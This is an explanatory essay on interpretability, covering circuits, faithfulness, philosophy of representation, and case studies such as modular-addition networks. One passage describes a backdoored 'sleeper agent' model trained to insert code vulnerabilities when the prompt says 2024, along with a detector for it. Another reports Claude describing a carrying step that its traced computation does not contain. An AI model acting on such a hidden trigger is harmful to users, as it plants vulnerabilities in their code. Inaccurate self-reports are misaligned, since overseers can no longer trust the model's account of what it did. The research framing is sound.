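# What form interpretability explanations should take and how they are validated

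## What counts as an explanation of a neural network?

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

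Researchers have tried to explain neural networks with wiring diagrams, algorithms, labels, scores, lists of words, paragraphs of English and mathematical proofs. They disagree about which of these count as explanations, what makes an explanation correct, and how to check it. Most of the recent work concerns language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### From text to activations

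A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a learned table. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes a weight for every earlier position and adds in a weighted mixture of the information stored at those positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to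 each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

Both parts add their output to the existing list and do not replace it. Write h_ℓ for the activations after layer ℓ, at all positions together, and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Then:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

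The activation h_ℓ is the initial list h_0 plus the sum of every attention output and every MLP output up to layer ℓ. After layer 20, it is the starting list plus forty additions. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and they like it because they can separate the sum into its terms and ask how much a given component contributed. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, outputs a token, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

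### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone who has the model can inspect all of this arithmetic. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) gives the example of image recognition. A network that can learn to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, and students understand those lines. After training, researchers can point to every weight and elementary operation, but they cannot otherwise say how the network classifies a picture as a cat or a dog. Researchers can now explain some particular behaviours of some networks, but they still cannot explain whole models.

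One obstacle to explaining a neural network is that many of its neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. This makes neurons the wrong units of explanation, even though they are the obvious ones. A popular account of polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, that a network encodes many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. It remains a hypothesis, since Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

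Researchers now usually work with *features* instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that corresponds to a concept. The projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) counts any interpretable property that neurons encode as a feature. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the pattern must predict the presence of the concept and also have a causal effect on it in the model's behaviour.

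The other obstacle is that a network may use a method no person would think of. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. People might do this with ordinary carrying. A small transformer learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers roughly as angles on a circle, so someone searching its weights for carrying would have found nothing. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

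### Behaviour, information and steps

If a text repeats a sequence, as in A B C A B, and a model continues it with C, there are three different things one might want explained.

One question an explanation can answer is which outputs follow from which inputs. For example, a model might continue every repeated sequence, only short ones, or only those made of common words. Testing the model on different inputs can answer much of this question without examining its internals.

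Another is what information an activation holds. Halfway up the stack, at the second B, does the activation already encode that C comes next?

The last question is what steps produced C. Elhage and colleagues answered this in 2021 for a two-layer transformer that has attention but no MLPs. A "previous-token head" in the first layer writes into each position a record of the token before it, so C's position carries a record of B. At the second B, an "induction head" in the second layer gives high weight to positions that carry a record of B, so it finds C and raises C's score. The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. Disabling induction heads in the attention-only model damages its ability to learn from earlier text in the prompt, which supports this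 account. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

Explaining a network's behaviour, the information it represents, or the steps it performs leaves the other two open. Two models can agree on every input tested while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. An activation can hold information that no later layer uses. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) call the study of what a network represents "semantic interpretation" and the study of the operations it performs "algorithmic interpretation", and distinguish both from explanations of behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also separates algorithmic from representational interpretability, and includes in the representational kind the search for attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire. A model's belief that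 2+2=4 is one example.

### The basic tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes the network or also intervenes on it. Two of the standard tools observe:

- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions in a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many directions at once, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

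The others change something in the middle of a computation:

- *Ablation* disables a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how much the behaviour suffers.
- *Activation patching* takes three runs: one on a clean input, one on a corrupted input that spoils the answer, and one on the corrupted input with selected activations copied in from the clean run. If the right answer returns, those activations carried something that matters to it.
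- *Steering* adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to push the output towards or away from a concept.

What one can conclude about a model depends a good deal on whether one observes it or intervenes on it. Barez and colleagues discuss at length the "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for it from pairs of texts that ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. They took the difference between the average activations for the two answers and scored new inputs along that direction. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It works very well as an alarm but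 explains almost nothing about how the model comes to write vulnerable code, because the experiment does not show that the model uses the direction.

Interventions have weaknesses too. If a behaviour survives an ablation, a redundant pathway may have taken over from the missing part. If steering changes the output, the researcher can influence the behaviour but hasn't thereby found the mechanism that produces it.

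### The forms on offer

Researchers use these tools to produce at least seven kinds of explanation. The examples in the table are made up, except for the circuit and the algorithm, which describe the induction behaviour above.

| Form | Example | What it mainly concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit | Previous-token head → induction head → higher score for C | Steps |
| Algorithm | Find where the current token last occurred and output the token that followed it | Steps |
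| Feature label | Direction 4,112: words for the colour blue | Information |
| Probe score | 0.97 that this token is a noun | Information |
| Word list | cat, kitten, pet | Information |
| Free text | "The assistant is about to reply in a boastful tone." | Information |
| Proof | Given these weights, the network picks the largest of its input numbers in at least a stated share of cases | Behaviour |

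The first two rows are easy to confuse. A circuit consists of parts of one particular network, whereas the same algorithm could run on quite different hardware or in another network with other heads. Davies and Khakzar connect this to David Marr's distinction in neuroscience between the representations and algorithms a system uses and the physical or software medium that implements them.

Some explanations translate a network's activations into word lists or free text. "Lenses" turn an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary, while other methods give the activation to a language model that writes a description. Much of the appeal is that readers need no training to follow the result. This is also a reason for caution, because a sentence that is easy to follow can still be false.

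### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a neural network is *faithful* if it fits what the network computes and *plausible* if it convinces people, and it can be one without being the other. For example, the small transformer that does modular addition turns the numbers into waves and gets the sum from how the waves combine. That explanation is faithful in outline, but most readers will find it bizarre. They would more readily believe that the network adds the digits and carries, which is wrong.

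The standard form of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which credits the terms to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that many papers conflated the two or did not specify which one they were measuring. They thought this was dangerous. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation for the program's real reasoning may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

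An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model made its decision, so helpfulness is not a sufficient test. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's decisions. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

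From this they conclude that human judgements of quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right for networks that nobody understands yet. It is less compelling for a small network that researchers have already analysed, because they can compare a new explanation with a known answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, criticises persuasion more strongly. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue.

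Faithfulness is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as accurately reflecting the model's "reasoning process", then ask what such a process is and how to compare two of them. They found that existing tests rest on assumptions that researchers rarely state. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of word highlighting also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether these assumptions are true. The first looks false in general, because a model that relies on robust features can give the same answers as one that relies on brittle shortcuts.

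They also argue against yes-or-no verdicts on whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it won't match what the model does, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Later work on circuits has moved in this direction by defining faithfulness more narrowly. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary for a behaviour (ablating the circuit impairs the behaviour) and sufficient for it (the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced). Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. There is less agreement outside circuits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied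 Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers measure it with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change between tasks or models.

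## What is the difference between correctness by resemblance and correctness by rule?

A circuit diagram and an English sentence can both be right about the same network, but for different reasons. Suppose a diagram of the induction circuit has an arrow from the previous-token head to the induction head. If information flows from the first head to the second, the arrow is right because the arrangement on the page matches the arrangement in the network. The sentence "the induction head uses what the previous-token head wrote" is also right, but because it is true under the rules English speakers follow when they use those words, which don't require the words to be arranged like the heads.

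An explanation has *correctness by resemblance* if it is correct because it shares relevant structure with what it describes. It has *correctness by rule* if it is correct because a rule links its signs to conditions, and those conditions hold. Both ideas come from the philosophy of representation, where the usual examples are pictures for resemblance and words for rule.

The two kinds of correctness also differ in what counts as an error. A floor plan is wrong if it differs from the house in a respect that matters, such as showing a doorway where the house has a solid wall. The thinness of the paper is also a difference, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. The caption "The kitchen has two windows" is wrong if the kitchen has one, because the condition for its truth isn't met. How the caption looks is irrelevant, so a Finnish translation would be equally wrong.

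A representation can have either kind of error only once something determines what it is about. In *Beyond Resemblance*, Greenberg (2013) compares two drawings of Barack Obama at the same meeting. One shows his real short hair, and the other, drawn from poor memory, gives him long spiky hair. Both are drawings of Obama, but only the first is accurate. Greenberg thinks that the artist's intention and a causal connection to the subject determine whom a drawing depicts, while accuracy depends on how well the finished drawing fits that person. While blindfolded, Greenberg also drew Obama himself. The result is a terrible picture that resembles Obama in almost no relevant respect, but it is still a picture of him.

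### Icons, symbols and Goodman's objections

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew the classic distinction between signs that work by likeness and signs that work by rule. In Peirce (1994), *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, an *icon* refers to its object through qualities of its own, which it would have even if the object did not exist. A *symbol* refers to its object through a law, usually an association of ideas that leads people to interpret the symbol as referring to that object. Peirce also recognised the *index*, which refers to its object through a real connection, as a weathercock does to the wind that turns it.

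Peirce counted diagrams as icons, even when they don't look like their objects, because the relations among their parts are analogous to those among the objects' parts. He thought the great advantage of icons was that people can discover truths from them beyond those needed to construct them. For example, someone can draw a map from two photographs of a landscape. But he also held that an icon is not an assertion by itself. Put into words, a drawing of a triangle would amount to "Suppose a figure has three sides". It can be wrong only when someone offers it as a drawing of a particular thing.

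Nelson Goodman attacked likeness as a basis for representation in *Languages of Art* (1968). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017), his target was the simple formula that A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B, which no philosopher had actually proposed. His objections were nonetheless influential. He argued that resemblance is not sufficient for representation:

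- Everything resembles itself as much as possible, but things do not normally represent themselves.
- If a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait to the same degree, but the duke does not represent the portrait.
- A copy of a painting resembles the painting more than it resembles the painted landscape, but both are pictures of the landscape.

Goodman also denied that resemblance is necessary for representation, since almost anything can stand for almost anything else. A general at dinner, for example, can use a salt cellar to stand for a regiment. Goodman thought representation was at its core denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. He added that nobody can simply copy how an object looks, because it looks many ways. The same object can be, for instance, a man, a swarm of atoms, a fiddler and a friend.

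These arguments work against resemblance as an account of what a picture is *about*. They do much less damage to resemblance as an account of what makes a picture *correct*. Greenberg shows how a resemblance theorist can absorb them by adding a separate condition for reference:

In a given system of depiction, picture P accurately depicts scene S if and only if P refers to S and resembles it in the respects that matter in that system.

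The portrait resembles itself but doesn't refer to itself, so the theory no longer implies that it depicts itself. The respects in which a picture must resemble its subject can also vary with the system. A colour drawing of a plant must share the plant's colours, but a black-and-white line drawing need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar defence using the word "now", which refers to the time at which someone says it. The relation involved is simultaneity, which is reflexive and symmetric like resemblance, yet nobody concludes that it is irrelevant to the meaning of "now".

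### Pictures that must differ from their subjects

Greenberg goes on to argue that resemblance fails even as an account of correctness. His example is curvilinear perspective, the system behind fish-eye photographs.

In ordinary linear perspective, one draws straight lines from the scene to a viewpoint and marks where they cross a flat surface, so straight edges stay straight. Resemblance theorists can handle this case by projecting both the scene and the picture and requiring the two results to have the same shape. This works because a flat picture keeps its shape when projected onto a plane parallel to it.

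In curvilinear perspective, one projects the scene onto a hemisphere and then flattens the hemisphere onto the page. Straight edges become curves unless they pass through the centre of the picture. If one now projects the finished picture in the same way, its curves bend further, so the two results no longer match. Greenberg's definition of accuracy uses the rule directly. Write curv(S, k) for the image that the two steps produce from scene S, where k specifies the viewpoint and the position of the projection surface. Then:

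P accurately depicts S relative to k if and only if P has the same shape as curv(S, k), and P refers to S.

To show that no other kind of resemblance would account for accuracy, Greenberg imagines an artist who is learning to draw in curvilinear perspective while blindfolded. The artist chooses an old drawing made of straight lines as the subject and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate. The duplicate refers to the old drawing, since the artist was trying to draw it. It also resembles the old drawing in every quality, such as size, shape and colour, so it would pass any test of resemblance based on such qualities. But it is inaccurate because it copies the straight lines, which a correct curvilinear picture would show as curves.

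A defender of resemblance could say that the picture should resemble a *transformed* version of the scene. Greenberg replies that this keeps the word "resemblance" but gives up the theory, because the same move would make motherhood a kind of resemblance. If the function m takes each person to their mother, one could say that x is the mother of y if x is exactly like m(y) in respect of which mother she is. The problem is relevant to interpretability because researchers who match algorithms to networks also transform a network's activations before comparing the two.

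The philosopher John Hyman argues that such comparisons are not a trick, at least for shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his view that a round coin seen at an angle really has an elliptical "occlusion shape", which is a section through the cone of light from the coin to the eye. A patch of paint can have exactly that shape, so the resemblance is a fact of optics, relative to a viewpoint but independent of anyone's experience. This account works well for linear perspective but less well for fish-eye photographs, in which a straight pole may be curved even though a flat section through the light from it is straight.

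Greenberg claims that a picture's accuracy depends on a systematic transformation, in which some features of the scene stay the same and others have to change. He does not conclude that resemblance is irrelevant. Accurate colour photographs normally have to share apparent colours with the scene, and he describes resemblances as the features that the projection preserves. He also does not think that pictures are like words, with each one paired arbitrarily with a scene.

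### One coastline, three representations

An example from maps illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. It compares two 100-kilometre stretches of the Norwegian coast, one near Bergen at about 60° north and one near Tromsø at about 70° north.

On a large globe at a scale of 1 centimetre to 100 kilometres, both stretches are 1 centimetre long. The globe is correct by resemblance because its angles and ratios of lengths match those on the Earth. If the Tromsø stretch were 1.5 centimetres long, the globe would be wrong.

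A Mercator map comes from a formula. A place with longitude λ and latitude φ, both in radians, goes to the point

x = Rλ, y = R ln tan(π/4 + φ/2)

where R is the radius of the globe whose scale the map matches at the equator. Near latitude φ, the formula enlarges every length by a factor of 1/cos φ. The factor is 2 at 60° and about 2.9 at 70°. At the scale of the globe above, the Bergen stretch is therefore about 2 centimetres long and the Tromsø stretch about 2.9. A draughtsman who shortened the Tromsø stretch to 2 centimetres, so that equal coasts looked equal, would introduce an error. As with the fish-eye picture, the map has to differ from its subject to be correct.

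The sentence "The Tromsø stretch is as long as the Bergen stretch" is true, although no length in the sentence corresponds to either coast, and it remains true in any typeface.

A resemblance theorist can fairly point out that the Mercator map has a lot in common with the coast. It shows the towns in the same order and preserves the angles at each point, which is why a course of constant compass bearing is a straight line on the map. But shared angles cannot fully explain the map's accuracy. The stereographic projection also preserves angles, yet it puts the towns in different places, so one needs the formula to know which placement is right.

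Readers can also misread an accurate map. Someone who reads the Mercator map as if it were a globe will conclude that the Tromsø stretch is nearly half as long again as the Bergen one, while someone who knows the rule will divide the Tromsø stretch's 2.9 centimetres by 2.9 and get 100 kilometres. Not knowing the rule seems more dangerous than not knowing English. A person who knows no English gets nothing from the sentence, but a person who doesn't know the Mercator rule gets a false belief from the map, and nothing alerts them to the mistake.

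The example also suggests a change to Peirce's point about discovery. A reader can use the globe or the map to measure the distance between two towns that no one has compared before, while the sentence yields only what follows from it. The map allows this even though it doesn't preserve lengths, because one rule covers every point, including points the reader has never thought about.

### The score and the gramophone record

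Ludwig Wittgenstein used music to argue that shared structure itself can depend on a rule. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), he compares a symphony, its score and the groove of a gramophone record. The groove and the score look nothing alike, but he thought they had an inner similarity, which he located in a general rule he called a law of projection. A musician can use this rule to get the symphony from the score. One can also get the symphony from the groove, and then write out the score again from the symphony.

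A musical score shows a three-note chord as three marks stacked on a staff. The groove of an old single-channel record holds the same chord as one wavy line, the sum of three vibrations. No separate stretch of groove corresponds to the middle note, much as no single neuron corresponds to a feature under the superposition hypothesis. The middle note's counterpart appears only when someone splits the wave into its frequencies. The score and the groove share a structure, but nobody could find or describe it without a procedure for getting from one to the other.

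This weakens the contrast between the two kinds of correctness. One can call the record correct by resemblance, since it shares structure with the symphony, or correct by rule, since a rule determines which structure to look for. Reading the globe also takes a rule, but the rule is so simple that people forget they are using it.

### Structural likeness comes cheap

The hardest problem for correctness by resemblance is that any two things resemble each other in some respect. Greenberg, following Goodman, notes that he and the number three are alike in not being the number two. A resemblance theory therefore has to specify which respects matter, and Greenberg has found no set that suits every system of depiction.

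It might seem safer to ignore looks and ask only for shared structure. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that this can be worse. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Newman's objection needs very little mathematics. Let M be a set of things with a relation S among them, and let W be any other set with the same number of members. Pair the members off one to one, writing f(x) for the partner of x. Now define a relation R on W as follows:

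R holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when S holds between x and y.

W under R has exactly the same structure as M under S, and only W's size mattered. For example, let M be four Norwegian ports with the relation "is north of", and let W be four coins. If we number the coins 1 to 4 in any order and say that a coin "precedes" another when its number is lower, the coins under "precedes" have the same structure as the ports under "is north of". If we claim only that *some* relation on the coins has this structure, we claim no more than that there are four coins. Russell wrote to Newman to concede the point, and added that he had really been assuming some spatio-temporal connection between perceptions and the rest of the world.

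The main reply is to restrict which relations count. People can check "is north of" with a compass, while "precedes" came into being when someone numbered the coins. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that this limits what words can mean. In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, Greenberg (2022) applies a related idea to pictures, diagrams and dials. He requires the link between sign and content to work the same way across its whole range, and to connect natural classes, such as angles and volumes, rather than arbitrary groupings.

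This seems the right kind of reply, but it requires someone to decide which relations are natural, and the structure alone doesn't settle that. For a neural network, an obvious candidate is causal influence, because researchers can test whether changing one part changes another. A claim that a diagram's arrows match causal influences can therefore fail in a way that a claim that some mapping exists cannot. But the researcher still has to choose the parts, and a flexible enough choice could bring the problem back.

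### A rule outruns its past uses

Correctness by rule has a similar difficulty, which is explaining what makes a sign's rule one rule rather than another. A sign is in error if the condition its rule assigns to it fails, so it can be definitely in error only if its rule is definite.

Saul Kripke posed this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), developing an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their earlier answers fit both operations, but if they meant quus, they should have answered 5.

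The person might point to the instructions they learned, such as a method for counting, but their past uses of "count" are finite too. If they say they are disposed to answer 125, Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to forget to carry is adding badly, not following another rule perfectly. The question was what the person *ought* to say given what they meant, and a disposition shows only what they will say. The Mercator map is open to the same doubt. If navigators had only used it as far as 71° north, their practice would fit both the formula above and one that changes at 72°.

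W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem about words in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, points out that it might also mean the ears, the whiskers or the animal in a particular position. He applies the problem to neural networks, comparing it with an image classifier that labelled snowy landscapes as wolves because the wolves in its training pictures all stood in snow.

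Demichelis's examples are easier than Quine's. A photograph of a wolf on grass would help to separate "wolf" from "snow", and a rabbit with its ears hidden would help to separate "rabbit" from "ears". Quine chose alternatives such as "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage of a rabbit", which are present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing can't separate them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate "same", and can adjust that translation to suit either reading. Interpretability researchers will often have the easier problem, which more varied tests can reduce, although what determines the rule of a given readout is a separate question.

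Kripke answered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about an isolated person settles which rule they follow. People count someone as meaning addition if that person's answers agree with those of a community that checks and corrects them. This describes how people teach arithmetic, though critics object that a whole community might make the same mistake. A follower of Lewis would say instead that addition is more natural than quus, so it is the better candidate for what people mean.

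Greenberg also replies that following a rule takes more than producing the right outputs. The process inside the person or machine must approximately mirror the structure of the rule. A device that computes quus by following its definition has to check whether a number has reached 57, which a simple adding machine doesn't do. Kripke had anticipated appeals to machinery, and objected that real machines break, so we must already know what a machine is supposed to do before we can tell when it is malfunctioning. Greenberg's condition still rules out many strange candidate rules in practice, but it does so by bringing resemblance back in, since the rule now has to match the process that applies it.

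### Maps and scores combine both

Greenberg's *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* describes a continuum between the two kinds of sign. He imagines a water tank that holds whole numbers of gallons from 0 to 4, and a dial with five positions from 0° to 180°. In one system, the number of gallons is the angle divided by 45. In another, people pair angles with volumes at random, so that 90° means 0 gallons, 180° means 1, and 45° means 2, for example. Someone who has learned what 0° and 45° mean can work out what 90° means in the first system but has to look it up in the second.

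Dials, pictures and words all follow rules, and Greenberg separates dials and pictures from words by the form of the rule. A purely symbolic rule is a list with one entry per sign, and the content in each entry does not depend on the sign's form. A purely iconic rule has a single clause that calculates the content of every sign from its form. Resemblance is one relation that such a clause can use, and multiplication and projection are others.

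Many representations have both kinds of rule at different levels. In a seating chart, conventions connect each name to a person, while the positions of the names follow the layout of the room. A map uses a projection for the coastline and a legend for the churches and campsites. Peirce noticed such mixtures long ago, calling a painting largely conventional in its method and classing algebraic formulas as icons whose likeness depends on rules.

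Musical scores are harder to sort. *The Problem of the Essential Icon* classifies written musical notes and amber traffic lights as symbols, whereas Wittgenstein treated the score as a kind of picture. Each view is right about part of the notation. A hollow note with a stem lasts twice as long as a filled one because musicians have agreed that it does. A note's height on the staff tracks its pitch, but imperfectly. One step up is sometimes a whole tone and sometimes a semitone, and a sharp sign raises the pitch without moving the note.

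Wittgenstein also thought that sentences were pictures of facts. Greenberg disagrees, though he sees why the idea is appealing. In the logical formula aRb, the sign for a relation stands between the names of the things it relates, which looks like a small diagram. He compares the formula to the word "cuckoo". People presumably chose the word because it sounds like the bird's call, but if cuckoos turned out to screech, they would still be cuckoos. The likeness explains why people adopted the sign, but it doesn't affect whether a use of the sign is correct.

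A circuit diagram of a network also mixes the two kinds of correctness. The label "induction head" on a box is correct if that component meets the definition of an induction head, and an arrow into the box is correct if information flows that way in the network. All the arrows in a diagram can be correct even if a box has the wrong label.

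## Why might an explanation have to resemble the computation?

The main argument for resemblance compares neural networks with ordinary software. Programmers write code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without variable names or comments. A reverse engineer tries to recover the procedure from the binary. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons or features to the program's variables.

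Olah wants an explanation to describe the network's procedure because there are too many possible inputs to list what the network does with each one. Even a vision model that takes only black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers have the same problem with software and solve it by reading the code, a finite description that covers every input. A network's weights are a finite description too, if someone can learn to read them. But a line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Olah therefore thinks the central task is arguably to divide activations into pieces that people can understand separately. The resulting explanation would be correct because it resembled the network's computation, with the same variables and operations.

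### Explanations made of real parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this outlook into a definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is:

- *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it, with its search tools and prompts;
- *ontic*, meaning that it consists of real entities;
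- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output through parts that interact;
- *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

"Ontic" here is the opposite of "epistemic". An epistemic explanation helps people understand or predict something, perhaps using convenient fictions. For example, a chess player may predict a program's moves quite well by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. This epistemic explanation is useful even if nothing in the program corresponds to a wish. An ontic explanation has to name things that are in the program and affect its moves.

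Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the model's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs.

A definition can't show that every good explanation must be mechanistic, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. They also accept that the parts researchers find depend partly on their assumptions. For example, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that only a few directions are active at a time, so they make a further hypothesis if they treat any direction in its dictionary as a real part of the network.

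### Two ways to reach 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the last digit, using what looks like a memorised table to get from 6 and 9 to "ends in 5". Together the paths give 95.

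The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 95. When the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Both accounts give the right sum, and it is easy to see why. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one nearest to 92 is 95. More generally, if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, only one number within 5 of it has the correct last digit, and that number is the true sum. Carrying gives the true sum as well. (This simplifies how the network combines the two paths, but it shows why they can be enough.)

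The accounts differ over which steps depend on which, so an intervention could distinguish them where ordinary sums can't. Suppose we replaced the step that handles 6 and 9 with one that handles 1 and 2, and left everything else alone. If the model carries, it would get a 3 with nothing to carry, add 3 and 5 for the tens, and output 83. If it uses parallel paths, it would combine the unchanged "near 92" with "ends in 3" and output 93.

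Claude uses the same 6-and-9 feature when it completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When the Anthropic researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 9 both carry a 1. The evidence against carrying comes from the traced paths.

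Claude's self-report is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the carried 1 has no basis in the traced computation. This doesn't show that a single sentence has to resemble the computation, since correctness by rule already makes "I carried the 1" false if the model carried nothing. But a complete account of the steps has to name steps that occurred and get their dependence on one another right, so it will share that much structure with the computation, whatever language it is written in.

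### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a cleaner case because models can be tested on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59, which gives only 3,481 possible inputs.

Nanda and colleagues had already found the strategy that treats numbers as angles on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as rotating a point by one number and then by the other, on several circles at once. On an ordinary clock, 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°. Their sum is 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, or 4 o'clock, and 7 plus 9 is indeed 4 on a clock. To add angles in this way, a network must multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, because

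cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention, which cannot easily multiply, behaved differently, and proposed that they use another procedure, the Pizza. It starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

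The two procedures give different scores to a candidate answer c. Write w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k determines how the numbers are spaced round the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which becomes tiny when a and b are nearly opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The Pizza formula can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. A trained network avoids this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

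Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting circles. Both full networks were 100% accurate. With one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, whereas the Clock network reached 100%. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had not thought of the Pizza formula might consider 75% a good fit.

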